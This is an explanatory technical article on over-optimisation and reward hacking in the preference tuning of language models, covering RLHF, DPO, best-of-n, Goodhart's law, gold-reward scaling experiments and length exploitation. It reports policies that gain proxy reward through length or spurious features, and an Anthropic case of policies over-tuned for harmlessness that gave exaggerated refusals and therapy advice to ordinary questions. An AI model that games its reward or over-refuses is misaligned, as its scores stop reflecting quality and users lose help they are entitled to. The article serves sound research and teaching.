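# Over-optimisation and reward hacking in preference tuning of language models

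## How preference tuning works and how it can go wrong

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements of which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. People usually make these judgements, but another language model can make them instead. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which did much to turn text predictors into usable chat assistants.

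Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers instead optimise a score that imperfectly tracks people's judgements. Moderate optimisation tends to improve the answers, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Heavy tuning can also make training unstable, narrow the model's output to a few patterns, weaken its reasoning, or worsen its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

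### From demonstrations to a reward model

Researchers at OpenAI developed the standard recipe for preference tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to instructions of all kinds, starting from the language model GPT-3, and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

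Preference tuning begins with supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Developers then train one copy of the fine-tuned model further. This copy is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. They keep a second copy frozen as the reference model, so that they can measure how far the policy has moved. For a given prompt, each model defines a probability distribution over answers. The policy produces answer y with probability π(y), and the reference model produces it with probability π₀(y).

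Contractors then ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking answers is often easier than writing good ones, but the rankings are noisy. In the summarisation project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(y), the reward for answer y. To connect rewards with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

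P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The labeler chose answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's.

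Only differences in reward matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Reducing preferences to one number loses information. If half the labelers prefer a short answer and half prefer a detailed one, the two answers end up with about the same reward, as they would if no labeler cared about length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats this compression of many human criteria into one score as a root cause of the failures.

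In the last stage, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Early projects mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and relied on the reward model's scores instead of human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

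### The objective and its optimum

Developers do not normally maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E(r(y)) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which the reference model gives one time in fifty, has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. The objective falls by β for each nat of divergence, so a small β means strong optimisation.

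Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the answers the reward model was trained on. The second reason bears directly on over-optimisation. In the InstructGPT project, most of the comparisons came from the supervised models, so the reward model was trained on few answers that those models were unlikely to write.

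The objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π‖π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy.

The ideal tuned model is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e, about 2.7,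 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.01. The increase is just as large when the difference in reward is an error in the reward model. A real training run only approximates this optimum, and may stop well short of it or miss it in other ways.

### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula allows developers to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

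r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. In that difference Z cancels:

r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β log(π⋆(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π⋆(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

What remains is to put this difference into the reward model's loss and write the trainable policy π in place of π⋆. The result is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

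loss = −E log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) )

The average is over the labelled pairs. Training is now ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and the policy also serves as its own reward model, with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the implied reward. Without the factor β, the quantity inside σ is the preference margin, which measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does.

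Preference tuning without a separate reward model still optimises a proxy for human preferences. The policy fits a Bradley–Terry score to a finite set of human choices and has to extrapolate to answers that no labeler saw. The loss also has no separate KL term to keep the policy near the reference model during training. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. This possibility is clear from the gradient of the loss and is discussed in a separate section below.

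### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the extra computation is needed each time the system is used instead of during training.

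Best-of-n has no β, but researchers can still place it on the same scale as a tuned policy by calculating its KL divergence from the reference model. The usual expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a KL divergence from that model of log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection raises that answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1)·E(log u), and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for sixteen and only 5.9 for a thousand, so it grows slowly as n increases.

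Several papers, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, treated the expression as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound on the true divergence. The argument above depends on the assumption that the same answer rarely appears twice among the n samples. This is reasonable for long texts, because each has a tiny probability, and the expression is then nearly right as long as n² times the probability of the most likely answer stays far below one. The assumption fails badly for short answers. If a model can reply only yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

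### Goodhart's law in three answers

The worry about optimising a substitute is older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert traces how this observation became Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

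Preference tuning optimises a measure called the proxy reward, which is meant to represent a standard called the gold reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The gold reward is the probability that the answer is acceptable, which is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy reward is a weighted average, with weight 0.6 on acceptability and 0.4 on a spurious feature that labelers happened to reward and that C has a lot of. The proxy rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst answer gets the highest score.

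Judged on the untuned model's output, this is a good proxy. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, because nearly all the output is A or B and the proxy ranks those two correctly. An evaluation on ordinary samples would rarely meet C. Gans shows that as β approaches zero the tuned policy gives C every time. Putting his scores into the formula for π⋆ fills in the path between the untuned model and that limit:

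| Setting | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| β = 0.1 (weak) | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.005 (strong) | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| β → 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

Weak optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, which is what the developer wanted. Mean acceptability peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035. By then B has almost no probability left, so stronger optimisation raises the proxy reward only by moving probability from A to C, which scores 0.02 higher. As β falls from 0.035 to 0.005, the mean proxy reward rises by less than 0.02 and mean acceptability falls by 0.31.

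Best-of-n has the same problem. Picking the best of four samples by proxy reward raises acceptability to 0.84, but with 19 or more samples C appears among the candidates so often that the result is worse than with no selection. Selecting at the point of use instead of training gives no protection here, because the selection relies on the same faulty score. Gans favours it for cases where a system's aims may change later, and the argument is sound for that purpose.

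Gans chose the numbers to make the effect visible. A real model can give far more than three answers, and nobody knows in advance which ones the proxy overrates or by how much. To test whether real tuning follows this rise and fall, researchers have measured the curve with a second, larger reward model as the gold standard.

### Over-optimisation, reward hacking, overfitting and collapse

Writers on the subject use these terms loosely, and the three answers help to separate them.

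Over-optimisation occurs when more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. In the example, this happens at every β below about 0.035. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that, in the usual training run, optimising a fixed reward model almost always improves the score from that model but does not always improve the answers by true human preferences. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is only an approximation. The example supports the narrower claim that a developer who could measure acceptability directly would stop where the gold reward peaks, but the proxy reward does not show where that is.

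Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through features that do not make the answer better. The term describes how the policy gets its score, and reward hacking can begin well before over-optimisation. At β = 0.1, the share of C has already doubled because of the spurious feature, yet the average answer has improved because A has taken much more of B's share than C has. Some authors reserve the term for cases with a net loss. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy, which in the example requires β below about 0.0083. Under that definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour but may be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy seldom or never shows, such as C.

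In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, which rules out every proxy of practical use. However, tuning with a KL penalty explores only policies close to the reference model, and a hackable proxy may do no harm within that smaller set.

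Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can earn high proxy reward even on prompts it was not trained on, because it has become better at what the proxy measures, and the error is in the proxy itself. The three-answer example has no training sample to overfit, yet the decline still happens. In practice the two problems can combine, because a reward model that overfits its comparisons becomes a worse proxy for the policy to exploit.

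Policy collapse is the loss of usable variety or fluency, ranging from a few recurring phrasings to a single repeated token. It can happen even when the reward is correct because, as Korbak and Perez point out, maximising any reward with no KL term ends in a degenerate distribution. If the developer in the example had optimised true acceptability with β approaching zero, the model would have given answer A, the best of the three, every time. Collapse can therefore come with a high or low gold reward, depending on where the policy ends up and whether the gold standard takes variety into account.

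### Learned and verifiable rewards

A learned preference reward estimates which answers people would favour, and it can be wrong about any answer unlike those in its training data. A verifiable reward instead comes from a check that a program can run, such as a test suite for code or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematical problem. Developers now commonly train on both. Wang and colleagues note that the checks can also miss flaws, since a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

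## The gold-standard reward experiment

To plot the rise and fall of the gold reward for a real model, researchers have to measure it at many levels of optimisation. This is expensive with human judges, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly and each point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Earlier projects had noticed over-optimisation in language models, but this was the first careful measurement of it.

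### A reward model in place of the labelers

The gold reward came from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model. For each pair of answers a policy had written to the same prompt, the researchers marked the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance.

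They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. They recorded the gold model's score during optimisation but did not optimise against it. Nearly all the PPO runs omitted the KL penalty, which would have limited how far the policy drifted from its starting point. To make the scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the untuned policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

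One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which illustrates a limit of the design. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a better-informed reward model, but it does not measure any gap between that model and human judgement.

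### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, explains the square root. Near the starting policy, a small change raises the reward in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Reward should therefore grow in proportion to √KL while the policy stays close to its starting point, and Anthropic's training runs did follow roughly straight lines on that scale for much of their length.

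The gold reward R rose along a similar line at first and then bent downwards. Its shape depended on the method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both laws, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast that gain erodes. Each method has its own separately fitted α and β, so an α from one law is not comparable with an α from the other.

The best-of-n law is a parabola, αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold reward peaks at α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the value of d at the peak, as the maximum gold score.) The gain over the untuned policy falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is four times its value at the peak.

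For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and equals βd there. It falls back to its starting value when log d = α/β. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The coefficients in the following table are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

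| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
| Peak gold reward | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 7.4 nats |
| KL where the gain is gone | 16 nats | 54.6 nats |

With these numbers, a developer would reach the best-of-n peak at about 150 samples per prompt and would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain. The decline after the peak is therefore mostly out of practical reach for best-of-n, but a reinforcement learning run can enter a similar decline if training continues long enough.

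The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the gold scores followed the predicted curve. They checked the reinforcement learning law by fitting the early part of each curve and extrapolating, which is weaker evidence because they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. That law also fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. A variant with log(1 + d) has a finite slope there, but it extrapolated worse. Researchers have since fitted the reinforcement learning law to DPO, which a later section covers.

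The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It rose roughly linearly with d, but their fits underestimated it at high KL. This is a difficulty for developers, who normally see only the proxy curve.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Since the peak lies at e^(α/β − 1), even a modest fall in β moves it much further out. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

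More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To test whether these proxies had simply had too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained some for four passes over the same data. The extra passes made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data helped substantially. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold. The researchers note that this last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

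The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected, though they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from tuning than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

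PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to gain gold reward and to lose it. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. KL is therefore a usable measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

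Developers had adopted the KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating the PPO experiment with penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, a penalised policy earned more proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no measurable extra gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them settle at a lower divergence. The effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping", which a developer can achieve without a penalty by ending the run sooner.

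The authors saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, and they mostly used the default settings for PPO. PPO also has a built-in restraint that keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point even without an explicit penalty. The authors could not explain why this restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

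### Why noise alone cannot make the curve fall

The simplest account of a faulty proxy is that it equals the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for good answers and partly for favourable noise, so the chosen answers are worse than one would expect from their scores. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named this regressional Goodhart in their taxonomy of Goodhart's law. It is a case of regression to the mean, which is also why the top scorers in one exam tend to do less well in the next.

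Let X be the gold reward and Z the noise, independent of each other and both normally distributed. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold reward is

E(X | s) = E(X) + (s − E(X) − E(Z)) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward only 1 point above average. The fraction at the end is a positive constant. More noise of this kind makes it smaller, which flattens the curve, but the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy score.

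Gao and colleagues expect a second mechanism, extremal Goodhart, to be mainly responsible for the downturn in the measured curves and for the β term in both laws. As optimisation proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and a pattern that held there stops holding. For instance, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were usually better may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They take the regressional part from α, as the difference between the early slopes of the gold and proxy rewards. They found that β shrinks as proxies grow, which fits the extremal explanation because a larger proxy should generalise better, but they did not test the two mechanisms separately.

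### Heavy-tailed errors

The noise in that calculation was normal, so very large errors were extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can achieve when large errors are more common. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Financial returns are a standard example.

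Suppose the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the untuned policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the untuned policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Their proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping those answers' relative probabilities unchanged. Since each of these answers scores more than t, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

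When U is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence can be enough to raise the average reward substantially. For example, if P(U > t) is 1/t³, giving answers above t = 10,000 a total probability of one in a thousand raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If P(U > t) is e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same change raises the average by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

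The result carries over to language models because adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text and the reward depends only on the finished answer, so any reweighting of the possible answers corresponds to some policy. If the true utility is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the same utility as the untuned one. The constructed policy therefore earns an enormous proxy reward with almost no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in the theorem utility only falls back to its starting level.

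The conclusion changes if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the utility V. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if utility also has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. The formula for the optimal policy makes this plausible, because its factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, exp(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so the developer gets the same utility as from optimising V directly. When X is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite, and the formula no longer defines a policy.

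The problem is not limited to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a policy that accepts any answer whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises indefinitely. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, and again assuming independence, average utility fell back to its untuned level when errors were heavy-tailed but grew without limit when they were light-tailed.

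Kwa and colleagues tested whether actual reward models have such tails. They used two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high reward also found nothing worth exploiting. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

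Light-tailed, independent errors should produce no over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on the utility, because features that inflate a proxy's score tend to make answers worse. In the previous section's three-answer example, the answer that the proxy overrated most was also the worst. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, while the open ones do not.

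Errors in the proxy that depend on an answer's utility can do damage even when they average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy errs only on answers whose utility lies between −1 and 1, with errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high proxy score is then far more likely to come from a large error on a middling answer than from an outstanding answer, so selecting for higher scores stops improving utility. For now, dependent errors are a better explanation of the failure researchers have observed than the heavy-tail theorem, which describes a failure that could occur.

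### Evidence from human judges

The synthetic experiment doesn't show whether people would see the same decline, but Stiennon and colleagues had found two years earlier that they do. They trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

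The over-optimised policies had moved far from their starting point. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from one with a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for their two final policies. Halving the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 nats to 19. The evidence is a single curve for a single task, with an early reward model, but it is still valuable in a way the larger synthetic study cannot be, because the judges were people.

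In another test they applied best-of-n selection, with n up to 2,048, to several reward models and to ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the reward models, so the rewards learned from human comparisons were better proxies. PPO and best-of-n gave summaries of similar quality at equal proxy reward, although PPO reached that reward with a larger KL divergence, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues later measured.

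Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation without collecting new human labels. They split Anthropic's comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then tuned the policy against the first model and scored its answers with the second, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model rated the policy higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

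The gap between the two reward models' scores shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one half of the data. It cannot reveal errors common to both halves, such as a bias that most labelers share, which is why Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive. The gap is also weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a fall in quality would be. When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a policy from different stages of training, the policy improved, but its ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

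Over-optimisation was plainer at an earlier stage of the same project, when many of the tuned policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, which a model can satisfy by refusing, and under-optimised for helpfulness, which is harder to learn. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. The section on defences discusses their main proposal, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, alongside ensembles.

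### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raise the gold reward, but the coefficients changed with the amount of data without a simple pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this gap in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by asking how much gold reward a developer can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats.

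Their model is deliberately simple. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may use them in any way. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the untuned policy is at most

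σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two separate arguments give the two terms inside the minimum. For the budget, a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimising over t gives a bound of σ√(2K), which matches the early rise with √KL in the older experiments. For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The developer can at best choose the top answer among the roughly 2pM relevant ones that the data covers, and the maximum of n normal variables grows as √(log n).

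Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the bound is tight up to that factor. The bound implies steeply diminishing returns to data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. They advise setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). If the constant of proportionality is 1, doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation.

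They tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each dataset size, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms are hardly distinguishable at that proxy size. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the predicted form fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. It also fitted well when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

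The fit extends smoothly down to 600 comparisons, well below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because the proxies were better pretrained. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, and larger datasets had more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. The curve therefore combines the benefits of more comparisons and more varied prompts. The experiment stopped at 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, so the true peaks for the largest datasets could lie beyond that.

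The new law revises the older picture by tying the attainable height of the peak to the amount of preference data, but it does not derive the fall after the peak. A bound on the gain produces a plateau, where further optimisation neither helps nor harms. In the paper's construction, the proxy score of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy and gold rewards are equal, and optimising the proxy harder cannot lower the gold reward. For the curve to fall, the proxy must overrate answers about which its data contains little information, as extremal Goodhart supposes. The theory does not explain how a trained reward model comes to do this.

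Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and also approximated the optimum of the KL-penalised objective by reweighting a fixed pool of answers according to their proxy scores. They did not test whether √(log M) also describes PPO runs judged by people.

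## Longer answers as a route to higher reward

The gold-reward experiments measured how far a policy's proxy reward departs from its quality, but not how the policy earns the extra reward. The best-documented way is to write longer answers. Earlier RLHF projects had noticed that answers grew longer during tuning, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length.

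### How much of the gain was length

The researchers tuned language models with 7 billion parameters on three public datasets. WebGPT contains about 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions. From Stack, they used 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, with the more upvoted answer treated as better. For RLCD, they used 40,000 pairs of assistant replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as one telling it to be unhelpful. The RLCD labels came from these instructions rather than from a judge.

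The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and tuned a policy against it with PPO and a KL penalty. They then grouped the answers from before and after tuning by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). They calculated the rise in average reward within each bin and averaged these rises, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average estimates how much reward rose for answers of similar length. The rest of the gain comes from the shift towards longer answers.

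| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before tuning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after tuning (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The share on Stack is low partly because answers there were already close to the experiment's length limit, so the policy could gain little by extending them. The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because tuning lengthened answers so much that few length bins contained answers from both before and after tuning. With a KL penalty three times as strong, WebGPT answers averaged 120 tokens, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 81% on RLCD and 44% on Stack.

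### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

r(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models, judged the results. Against the supervised model, the length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies tuned with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Each win rate is based on 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the two kinds of policy are within the noise.

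A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators does not fully explain the length-only policy's win rates. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Removing the KL penalty made the length-only policy's answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD but cut its win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding would take the policy far from the reference model, so the penalty pushes it to add more descriptive text instead, and a reward for length can then indirectly improve the content.

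No people judged these answers, so the experiment cannot show that people prefer longer ones. It also compared each tuned policy with the supervised model, not with the other policy, so similar win rates do not mean equally good answers. It does show that a win rate of about 60% in this kind of evaluation is no evidence that a reward model has captured anything subtler than length.

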